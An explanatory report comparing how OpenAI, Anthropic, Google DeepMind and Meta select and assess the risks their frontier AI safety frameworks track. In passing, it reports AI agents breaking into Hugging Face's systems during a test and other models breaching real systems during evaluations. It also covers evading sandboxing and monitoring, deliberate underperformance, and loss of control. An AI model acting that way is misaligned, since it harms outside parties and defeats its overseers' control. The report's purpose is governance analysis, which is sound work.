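# How AI Developers Decide Which Risks Their Safety Frameworks Track

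## What a safety framework is and what listing a risk commits a developer to

A safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out which severe dangers it will test them for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Each applies to "frontier" models, the most capable of their day, and covers only very large-scale harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses "severe harm" for anything that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Other policies, such as customer terms of use, cover smaller harms.

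A safety framework lists only a few dangers, and most of what can go wrong with an AI system is not among them. For each listed danger, the developer promises to test every major model before release, to have safeguards ready by a set point and, in the worst case, to stop development. It promises none of this for other dangers, so it matters who decides what goes on the list and by what test.

Safety frameworks are recent. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, first proposed the idea, and Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates version 1.0 of its framework to 17 May 2024, and Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts the company as the third frontier developer to adopt one. Days later, at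 a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed commitments that included publishing a framework of this kind. The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and California enacted its Transparency in Frontier AI Act that September, with effect from January 2026. To meet both, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

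### From a danger to a decision

Safety frameworks have much the same parts from one company to the next. A developer begins with a risk category, such as biological weapons or cyberattack. For each category, its staff write threat models, which describe who or what could cause the harm, by which steps, and where an AI model would help. From the threat model they derive a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make the harm meaningfully more likely. Tests called capability evaluations show how close a given model is to the threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer must put safeguards in place, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring users, or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Somebody with authority then decides whether the safeguards are good enough for the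 company to release the model or, at the highest capability levels, to continue building it.

Companies start at different points in this chain. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff identify the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then set a threshold, called a Critical Capability Level, at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. The company also sets lower "alert thresholds", meant to give warning that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, works out the scenarios that could produce each one, and asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to any of them.

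A developer can specify all of these elements and still have a good deal of discretion. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", because the science of assessing AI risk is young.

### Biological weapons on OpenAI's list

OpenAI's full obligations apply to what it calls Tracked Categories. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, has three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the biological and chemical category, the threat model for the lower threshold concerns people outside any government who use known agents. If a model can teach them what they lack, more of them could attempt an attack, and more often. OpenAI considers biological weapons potentially worse than chemical ones, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for both.

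OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Domain experts wrote the tests, which include topics such as troubleshooting a laboratory process. OpenAI also tests whether a model can carry out steps itself, such as ordering precursor materials online. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the highest settings and the best supporting software they can find, because a determined attacker would try to do the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since someone may later find a better way to elicit that ability.

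OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. Slower studies, which OpenAI calls deep dives, check whether the automated scores accurately reflect the model's capabilities. These can include probing by human experts and laboratory trials. Staff then compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. It weighs all the evidence, so it can decide that a model has not crossed a threshold even if a test score is above the preset level.

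High is one of two thresholds in this category. A model reaches it when it gives a novice real help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI measures the help against what that person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must bring its security up to its High standard, and it must have safeguards against misuse that meet the High standard before anyone outside the company gets the model.

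To show that it has done so, OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report, which lists each way the harm could come about, the measures against it, the evidence that those measures work, and the risk that remains. OpenAI says it might argue in the report, for example, that malicious users cannot get the dangerous help because the model refuses and withstands attempts to trick it, that monitoring would catch them before they did unacceptable damage, or that only people who would not misuse the model have access to it.

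OpenAI's duties at the High level vary by risk category. In cybersecurity, it adds safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour once its staff use the model internally on a large scale. In AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, High requires only security controls.

Critical, the upper threshold, covers new kinds of danger. In biology, a model would reach it if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel agent, comparable to those in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control, which includes anthrax and smallpox. OpenAI writes that this could cause millions of deaths. A model would also reach the threshold if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat with no human involved. At this level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it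 plans a release, and it commits to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI made these promises to itself and kept some discretion over them. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which company leadership can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. AI Lab Watch's critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found version 2 clearly better than its predecessor. But it objected that OpenAI had generally not said how sure it must be that a safeguard works, and that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". The objection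 is fair as far as the text goes, because the framework attaches no number to "sufficiently minimize", the standard on which every release depends.

### What happened when a model reached Critical

The upper threshold was first tested in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model then in development. A few weeks earlier, during a test, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response to both events. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned training run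 on hold for longer. It also extended automated monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and it put the computing overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's evaluators had seen Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and build a working attack from them that took control of the host computer. In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It had already restarted the large training run on 28 August.

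How far this amounted to a halt is debatable. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls, so work on Astra never stopped entirely. OpenAI also gave the formal rating and the all-clear on the same day, so it never had a model it called Critical while calling its safeguards inadequate. But the pauses were real and expensive, and OpenAI began them on a suspicion, before it had proof. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it was still promising to "evolve" the document, and two weeks later it rated Astra against the threshold defined in the 2025 text.

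### A risk left to usage policies

A developer can still address a risk that its safety framework does not track. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in version 2. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) described the new version as bringing "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". For persuasion, the company now relies on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on rules that forbid customers to use its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations.

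If a new OpenAI model were far better than the last at changing people's political opinions, the Preparedness Framework would not require the company to measure that before release, report it to the Safety Advisory Group, publish a result or delay the launch. The framework sets no threshold for persuasion. OpenAI might well do some of these things anyway, since it says it continues to study how persuasive its models are. A usage policy mainly governs what customers do with the product, whereas the duties attached to a Tracked Category fall on the developer, mostly before anyone outside the company has the model.

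Between the two lies an intermediate status. OpenAI studies some risks, nuclear weapons among them, as "Research Categories", without yet setting thresholds for them.

### The lists in late 2026

| Developer and document | Categories covered |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; harmful manipulation (no risk tiers set) |
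| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control |

"Loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and "misalignment" means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's policy also has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for the automation of AI research, among others. Every developer discussed here covers biological weapons, but they differ on other risks. Google DeepMind sets a critical level for manipulation. OpenAI names manipulation only in the document it wrote to satisfy the law, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to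 testing before it.

Developers can also list the same risk but commit to different duties. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds, the company requires deployment safeguards only for external release, not for internal use or further development. OpenAI's Critical threshold also applies during development. Some of the practical work still looks similar. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the October release of its newest model, has separate parts on threat modelling for weapons of mass destruction, each tier of threshold, outside testing, and whether the model might deliberately have underperformed.

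OpenAI's entry may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) added that in July OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team, which owned the framework. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described duties that go beyond version 2 of the framework, including a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release.

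Each developer decides which risks its own framework tracks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and advises on changes to the list. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer oversees the process. Frontier Risk complains that Google DeepMind's framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". All three companies consult outside experts, who advise but have no vote. OpenAI has written down the test it applies, which was partly inspired by an earlier version of Meta's framework. A risk becomes a Tracked Category if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

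## The published tests and the rule that a risk must pass all of them

OpenAI had no such test when it published the beta of its first framework in December 2023. OpenAI (2023) named four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It gave three reasons for keeping the categories separate, but little explanation of why it chose these four. Prompts or extra training aimed at one field can draw more ability out of a model in that field, so OpenAI wanted to test each field with a specially adapted model. Separate categories also let it assign specialists to each one and design narrow safeguards that would disrupt less than broad ones.

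The closest OpenAI came to a rule for choosing categories was its remark that it had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" required for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. The aim was for at least one category to reveal the danger on any route to catastrophe. That rule judges the list as a whole, so OpenAI could drop a category only by showing that the others would catch the same scenarios. The tests it adopted in 2025 judge each risk separately, without considering whether another category would catch the same scenario. For instance, the beta framework's persuasion category also included the tests for deception and social engineering. When OpenAI removed persuasion, those two abilities reappeared in the Research Categories on undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy.

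### The wording of the tests

Meta (2025) set four pass-or-fail criteria in its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025. OpenAI published five of its own two months later. In April 2026, Meta reissued its framework under a new name and reworded one of the four criteria.

| Test | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Staff can identify a causal pathway to the catastrophic outcome and define at least one "simulatable" threat scenario along it | Staff can identify a causal pathway to severe harm in the capability area, enabled by frontier AI | Unchanged |
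| Measurable | No separate test | OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm" | No separate test |
| Severe (Meta: "catastrophic") | The outcome would have "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects" | A plausible threat model in the area would create severe harm, as OpenAI defines it | Unchanged |
| Net new | Existing tools and resources cannot currently produce the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost | As Meta, with 2021 as an example date for "existing" tools, and "without access to frontier AI" | As in 2025, but "without access to general-purpose AI" |
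| Instantaneous or irremediable | Once the outcome occurs, people feel its catastrophic impacts immediately, or the impacts are inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | The same, for "severe harms" | Unchanged |

The obvious difference is that Meta has no separate test for measurability. Its closest requirement falls under "plausible", which calls for a scenario that staff can simulate. This isn't quite the same, because staff might be able to simulate a fraudster's conversation with a victim without knowing whether a model's score tracks losses across a whole economy. Meta's arrangement also makes its exclusions harder to interpret, since a risk that nobody knows how to simulate fails the "plausible" test however likely the harm is. In practice, Meta seems to apply something like OpenAI's measurability test. Its 2026 framework sets aside several outcomes as emerging because they need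 more research "before they can be rigorously measured" and designated as catastrophic.

The companies also apply their tests to different things. Meta judges an outcome, such as the spread of a known weapon to unskilled groups. OpenAI judges an area of capability, which qualifies if it creates a risk that passes all five tests. The way OpenAI draws the boundaries therefore affects what it tracks, because a broad area can include risks that would fail the tests if judged alone. In 2025 OpenAI removed nuclear weapons from the category they had shared with biological weapons and stopped tracking nuclear weapons. It also split model autonomy into parts and tracked only one of them, self-improvement.

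Meta's rewording of "net new" affects how long a risk stays on the list. Under the 2025 text, a rival's AI model could count as an existing tool, so a harm that became possible through that model might no longer be new. The 2026 text rules out that reading by excluding all general-purpose AI. The added words are nearly identical to OpenAI's, so the two companies may have borrowed from each other. Meta's April 2026 change log lists the new thresholds, risk domain and reporting duties but omits this change.

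Meta also notes that some catastrophic harms that fail the tests "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable". It says that these harms remain serious, but that other safety processes at the company deal with them.

In June 2025 the developers' own industry body published a common account. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) drew on the frameworks of its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It describes four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework:

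- heightened marginal risk, meaning that the model adds danger and is more than a substitute for tools such as search engines;
- severity and scale;
- credibility, meaning a credible pathway to extreme harm;
- velocity and irreversibility, meaning that the impact could be instantaneous or potentially irreversible.

These correspond closely to Meta's four but do not include measurability. The Frontier Model Forum is more explicit about plausibility than either company. It holds that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, and that the potential for catastrophe can justify including low-probability scenarios, though it warns developers against becoming overly speculative. It also argues that people in different jurisdictions generally acknowledge these risks, whereas culture may shape how they see other harms from AI. Neither company makes this a test. The report is good evidence of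 what the member companies could agree on, but weaker evidence that they picked the right features, since the Forum was describing its own members' practice.

### Why a risk has to pass every test

Meta writes that it seeks to consider risks that satisfy "all four criteria". OpenAI treats a capability as a Tracked Category "if" it creates a risk that meets its five criteria. Read strictly, this would let it track other capabilities too, but OpenAI defines Research Categories as capabilities that do not meet the criteria, so all five are requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also reports that a capability counts as relevant only if it meets all five.

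Neither company argues at length for requiring a risk to pass every test, but there is a reasonable case for it. Safety frameworks take a lot of effort and are rather specialised. That effort makes little sense for a small harm, which usage policies can handle. It also achieves little if people can already do the same damage without AI, because withholding the model would not stop them. A framework is less necessary when a harm is slow and repairable, because the developer has time to respond after it appears. And a developer that cannot test for a danger cannot tell when a model has reached the threshold. On this view, each test checks whether a framework suits the risk, and a risk that fails any of them should be handled another way.

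The argument holds only if the other tool exists and somebody uses it. The rule also treats a risk that narrowly fails a test the same as one that fails completely. A harm that could kill millions, but over two years and with some chance of repair, is left off the list just as a trivial one is.

A risk must pass every test, but the rule is a little less strict than it sounds because two of the tests can be passed in more than one way. A harm can be either instantaneous or irremediable, and it can be net new in its scale, in who could cause it, or in what it would cost to cause.

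### What the rule does to errors

Suppose a developer applies five tests, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of serious risks. If the errors are independent, a serious risk has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing all five, so the developer leaves 41% of serious risks off its list. With four tests, the number Meta uses, it leaves off 34%.

Requiring a risk to pass all five tests excludes more serious risks than a single test would, but it also excludes far more minor ones. Suppose there are 100 serious risks and 1,000 minor ones, and each test independently passes 90% of the serious risks and 50% of the minor ones. A single test would produce a list of 590 risks, 90 of them serious. All five together would pass only about 3% of the minor risks (0.5 to the fifth power), producing a list of about 90, of which 59 are serious. A company could plausibly test each new model for 90 dangers, but it could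 not do so properly for 590, and the serious ones would get less attention among the rest.

The tests' errors are probably not independent, though. If every serious risk wrongly rejected by one test failed them all, the developer would exclude only 10% of serious risks. But if the errors on minor risks coincided in the same way, the developer would track half of the minor risks, and five tests would do no better than one. If no two tests ever wrongly rejected the same serious risk, the developer would exclude 50% of serious risks.

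The published tests overlap considerably. OpenAI's severity test requires a plausible threat model, which is most of what its plausibility test requires. Its staff also need that threat model to judge whether an evaluation tracks the harm closely. Meta mentions irreversibility under "catastrophic" and asks about remedies again under the last test. A serious risk that nobody has studied much will therefore tend to fail several tests together, which would bring the figure down from 41% towards 10%. It would also mean that OpenAI's five tests are fewer than five separate checks, and that they mostly measure how much work people have already done on a risk.

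Nobody has measured the real error rates, and the 10% and 50% here are illustrations. Whatever the rates are, if a risk must pass every test, adding a test can remove risks from the list but never add one.

A developer could loosen the rule, at a price. With the same illustrative error rates, and independent errors, the options compare as follows.

| Rule | Serious risks left off | Minor risks let on |
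|---|---|---|
| Pass all five tests | 41% | 3% |
| Pass plausibility and severity, and two of the other three | 21% | 12.5% |
| Pass any four of the five | 8% | 19% |
| Pass any three of the five | 1% | 50% |

Accepting risks that pass any four of the five tests avoids most of the strict rule's misses but admits six times as many minor risks. It would also admit a risk that has no causal pathway to harm, or one that is not severe, if it passed the other four tests. The mixed rule avoids this by requiring both a causal pathway and severity, without which there is nothing to guard against, while allowing some leeway on novelty, speed and measurability. It misses about half as many serious risks as the strict rule.

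A developer could instead score each risk on each test, weight the scores and list the risks with the highest totals. A large enough harm could then be listed even if it were partly repairable. But scoring needs numbers, and the Frontier Model Forum says that estimates of frontier AI risk are mostly qualitative. It adds that where numbers exist, they often come from expert consultation because historical data is lacking. A company could also adjust the weights until it got the list it wanted, and outsiders would find that hard to spot. With pass-or-fail tests, a critic can ask which one a risk failed.

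The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Listing a minor risk wastes testing effort and perhaps delays a product, but a company that leaves off a serious one may release a model without checking it for a harm that could kill thousands of people. This favours a looser rule than requiring a risk to pass all five tests, at least until the list grows so long that the testing suffers. OpenAI's Research Categories make a wrong exclusion less serious, since a risk that fails a test may still get some study. A later review can also correct a mistake if the harm has not already happened.

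### Who applies the tests and who can change them

OpenAI applies its five tests at the end of a "holistic risk assessment". Staff draw on internal research and, where they think it appropriate, on academics, independent experts, industry bodies, the US government and legal mandates. If they conclude that a capability presents a real risk of severe harm, OpenAI "may decide" to monitor it as a Tracked or a Research Category. Staff therefore use judgement both before they reach the tests and when they apply them.

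OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. The board can reverse a decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the people who apply the tests can also change them.

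Under OpenAI's first framework, the 2023 beta, a team proposing a change had to submit the new text with a summary of the evidence for and against it. The beta also made the Preparedness team responsible for looking for unknown dangers and making the case for new categories. Version 2 contains neither provision, and the Preparedness team reportedly no longer exists.

OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially update" it, but not to announce the review or its result. It commits to publishing which evaluations it ran on a model, what they showed, and why it decided to release the model. It is not obliged to explain why a risk is on or off the list, though in 2025 it did explain its changes in a note of several paragraphs. It came closest to publicly applying the tests for tracking a risk when it called AI self-improvement "plausible, net new, and potentially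 irremediable". It kept biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity on the list, and for these it set out threat models and thresholds but did not go through the tests one by one.

Meta's rules are firmer on paper. It identifies new catastrophic outcomes in workshops, with outside experts where it considers them relevant. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk confirm changes to the framework. Meta must update the framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that the company is not following it. It also promises to publish a justification for each modification in the change log. The 2025 version contained neither the deadline nor that promise. The April 2026 log lists the changes but rarely includes reasons for them, so it is still unclear what Meta's published justifications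 will look like.

An outsider can't estimate how often either company makes the wrong decision about listing a risk, because neither publishes a record of every risk it considered and its finding on each test.

### The status of OpenAI's rewrite

When Axios reported the rewrite in August 2026, it dated most of the framework to 2023, but OpenAI added the five tests in April 2025. OpenAI's own post the same day gave no date for a new version and did not mention the tests. The changes it described concern safeguards, which affect how OpenAI handles a dangerous model, not how it chooses which risks to track. But the post also said OpenAI needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", so the list of tracked risks could change too.

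No version of the framework after version 2 appears to be public, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) still applied the existing framework to Astra at its release on 3 September. The extra safety reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk* determine when OpenAI examines a model, not which risks it examines. So the five tests appear to remain in force, and OpenAI has given no public sign of whether it will keep them.

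OpenAI could add risks to the tracked list without changing its tests. In 2025 it left out long-range autonomy and autonomous replication (a model's ability to survive and copy itself) because the threat models for them were "not yet sufficiently mature", but said both could qualify later. The Hugging Face break-in has since given the company a real case to build a threat model on.

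## How developers find the hazards they then test

OpenAI could study the Hugging Face break-in because it had happened. Most of the dangers on developers' lists never have, so someone has to think of them before a company can ask whether they are plausible or severe. A danger nobody thinks of never goes through the selection tests, and readers can't tell from the published list that it is missing. Meta describes its search at some length, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each give the subject about a paragraph.

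### From a workshop to a test at Meta

Meta begins by writing down the abilities it expects a planned model to have, how it will release the model and how much computing power the model will need. It then looks for similar existing models, which it calls a reference class, and uses them to predict which risks it will have to assess.

Meta looks for new hazards through threat-modelling exercises, which it runs periodically and when a model has new abilities that might pose novel risks. These are usually workshops in which experts, including outside experts "where relevant", try to identify new catastrophic outcomes or new ways of causing known ones. Meta says that assessing certain risks requires working with government officials, who have the necessary knowledge. It also draws on published research, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses.

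Meta's staff then work backwards from the harm. One cybersecurity outcome Meta considers is mass casualties or significant financial loss through long-running fraud, extortion and scams. Staff write a threat scenario that could produce this outcome, in which criminals use AI to automate most of a scam, from choosing victims and winning their trust to moving the money, at far lower cost than without it. They then list the abilities a model would need, which might include running tens of thousands of realistic accounts across several platforms, or passing money through chains of accounts without triggering anti-laundering controls. Finally, staff and outside experts study how scam operations work today, identify the bottlenecks, and design an evaluation for each one that AI could plausibly remove.

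Meta starts from outcomes because it expects them to change less than models do. That seems right, since a power grid collapse is the same disaster whichever model helped cause it. But people who start with a list of disasters will mostly find new routes to disasters they already recognise, and it is much harder to find an outcome nobody yet has reason to fear this way.

Meta changed its method for loss of control because it judged that many of the possible harms "may not be reasonably foreseeable". Its staff looked for safeguards that would have to fail on many different paths to harm, instead of trying to list the harms. They chose the company's ability to understand a system before release and its ability to monitor the system in operation. Meta assumes that if both fail and a system stops behaving as intended, a catastrophe will eventually follow. This lets it prepare for harms it cannot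 describe, provided it has picked the right safeguards.

Meta may not have picked enough safeguards to track. In April 2026 it left two others among its emerging risks: people's capacity to oversee AI decisions, and containment, meaning the ability to keep a system within the organisation's boundaries, including during tests. The Hugging Face break-in that July was a failure of containment, a hazard that Meta's staff had already found and the company had listed for further research.

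### The other three companies

OpenAI lists sources for its "holistic risk assessment", such as its own research and outside experts, but does not describe the steps. It does not mention a workshop, set a schedule for the search, or specify what the search should produce. It reviews its Tracked Categories periodically, or when it learns "significant new information". OpenAI writes that it learns a lot about existing risks from past releases, but that a new kind of risk may require strong safeguards against a harm that has never occurred.

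OpenAI had also foreseen something close to the Hugging Face incident. Its 2025 framework warned that a model with High cyber abilities that could also act alone over long periods might get past sandboxing (the isolation of a model from other systems) and monitoring, which could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that the incident made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions had not been strong enough. A wider search for hazards would not have corrected this, because OpenAI had already identified the hazard but underestimated it.

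Google DeepMind staff start from what they know about a model, including its abilities, its tendencies, and the tools and access it will have. They also draw on internal lists of risk types, their own expertise and relevant outside research. They then analyse each potential risk to decide whether it could be significant or severe. This process has produced the company's four risk areas, for which staff write specific scenarios and set thresholds. Staff continue to look for other areas.

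Google DeepMind (2025) called this process "systematic risk identification" when it announced the previous version of its framework. The published description only partly supports the word "systematic" because it covers what staff consult and the question they ask, but not how they work through the possibilities, so an outsider could not repeat the exercise. It mentions outside research but no outside people at this stage, although the company says it may consult governments and others more generally.

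Anthropic's process for selecting risks is the hardest to follow because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no section on it. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, rules for periodic Risk Reports, and governance. The best evidence of how the company selects risks is the change log that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also split its threshold for AI research into one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

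These entries suggest that Anthropic's staff settle on a threat model and then adjust the threshold to fit it. The entries don't cover where the threat models come from or what criteria a risk must meet to get one. The log does include a case where publishing a threshold helped improve it. Version 3.0 referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI's overall abilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive, and Anthropic clarified that it meant the former. But outside readers can give this kind of feedback only after the company has decided to have a threshold.

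Of the four companies, only Meta and OpenAI publish selection tests. The absence of published tests has not made the other companies' lists shorter. Google DeepMind covers nuclear weapons and manipulation, neither of which OpenAI tracks. But outsiders who challenge a decision by one of the companies without published tests have no such test to argue from.

### What established methods find and miss

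Engineers and safety regulators were searching for hazards long before AI companies were, and several of their methods have counterparts in these frameworks. The simplest is a checklist of known hazards, which a team goes through item by item. Google DeepMind's internal risk lists presumably work like this. A checklist keeps a team from overlooking known hazards, but it cannot include those nobody has identified yet. Companies that borrow from each other's lists will also share omissions. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that all its members covered at least two of three areas, which it called an emerging consensus: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. The companies may agree because these are the right areas, or because they have all read the same research.

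A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and breaks it down into the failures or steps that would have to combine to cause it. Meta's procedure is similar. As an illustration, if an attacker had to complete all five stages that OpenAI lists for a biological weapon, with an independent 50% chance at each, the chance of completing all five would be about 3% (0.5⁵). If a model raised the chance at two of the stages to 90%, the overall chance would rise to about 10% (0.9² × 0.5³). Analysts look for bottlenecks because help with a stage adds little if the attacker would probably have managed it anyway, or if another stage remains almost impossible. Meta reasons this way about nuclear weapons, where it thinks access to materials is a bigger obstacle than lack of expert knowledge.

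Fault trees are good for finding combinations of steps that people would overlook if they considered each step separately. Their weakness is that analysts have to choose the event at the top of the tree. The Frontier Model Forum recommends also working in the opposite direction, from what a model can do to the harm that might follow, because good threat modelling usually combines both approaches.

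Scenario workshops help experts from different fields find unfamiliar events by combining what they know, but the results depend heavily on who attends. The Forum's examples of invited experts are biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists, who will tend to propose hazards from their own fields. The Forum says some developers consult experts in fields their current risk lists don't cover, which should help correct this bias. It also mentions surveys, forecasting studies, tabletop exercises that simulate how a crisis might unfold, and the history of comparable technologies.

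Incident review starts from something that went wrong, so investigators don't have to imagine the hazard. It cannot warn of a harm that has no precedent, and it works only if somebody notices the incident. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. One company's disclosure may therefore lead another to find incidents it had missed. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters and people can learn from them with less harm.

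In open-ended red teaming, skilled people try to make a model do something dangerous, without a fixed list of things to look for. This can turn up abilities that nobody thought to test, but it reveals little about future models or about harms that appear only when millions of people use a system for months. Developers also seem to use red teaming mainly to test for dangers they have already listed, rather than to search for new ones. Meta carries it out for cyber, chemical and biological risks once a model performs well enough in those fields. OpenAI lists it among the ways to check whether a model has reached a threshold.

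### Harms without an attacker

Threat modelling came to AI from cybersecurity and national security, where analysts work out what an enemy might do. The Frontier Model Forum defines it as anticipating how "various threat actors" might use frontier AI to cause harm. The Forum acknowledges that AI frameworks focus more on deliberate misuse than aviation safety work, which is mainly concerned with unintended failure. Developers now include some dangers with no human attacker, chiefly loss of control. But starting from a possible attacker is a poor way to find harms that nobody intends and no single system causes.

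The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, pointed out early on that developers may overlook how their systems interact with others across society. Its submission to the US standards agency, *Scaling AI Safely*, compared the problem to climate change, in which no one company's emissions cause the sea to rise. The way companies frame the question makes this oversight more likely. Meta asks whether its own model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, and defines that as being a material factor. If twenty similar models together caused a harm, each company could truthfully say that removing its model would make little difference.

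The Federation also assessed how well developers covered the possible risks, when only Anthropic and OpenAI had published full frameworks. Under its first criterion, breadth, a good framework should cover weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy, misuse such as cyberattack, harmful effects on users such as persuasion, and unknown future risks. OpenAI's beta framework addressed all of these. Anthropic's first policy did not mention persuasion as such. The Federation judged both policies worthwhile but not specific or cautious enough, and weak on structural risks, which arise from many systems acting together.

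The Federation made this judgement without assigning scores, using criteria it had adapted partly from the two documents it was assessing. A hazard that neither company had considered could therefore easily be missing from the criteria too. Both companies have since replaced those documents, and OpenAI has dropped the commitment on unknown risks that the Federation cited.

### When the company that searches also sells the product

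At all four companies, the people who look for hazards work for the business that will sell the model. Every hazard they add to the list brings more testing and possibly a delayed launch. Even staff acting in good faith may spend less time on a possibility that would be expensive to confirm, or ask for more evidence before they take it seriously. Colleagues who have built a system together also tend to share assumptions about it. The European code of practice goes further than voluntary frameworks by prescribing steps for identifying risks.

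Developers can reply that their own staff know the models best and can study them before anyone else has access, so a search run entirely by outsiders would miss things too. Meta also invites outsiders to its workshops. In April 2026, Anthropic changed its policy so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies revise their frameworks repeatedly and can include new risks as understanding improves.

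Anthropic's arrangement goes furthest, because a body outside management has a say in who the reviewers are. They examine the company's account of the risks from its models, so they can notice a hazard that the account leaves out. Meta itself decides when an outside expert is relevant. Later revision comes too late for a harm that gives no warning.

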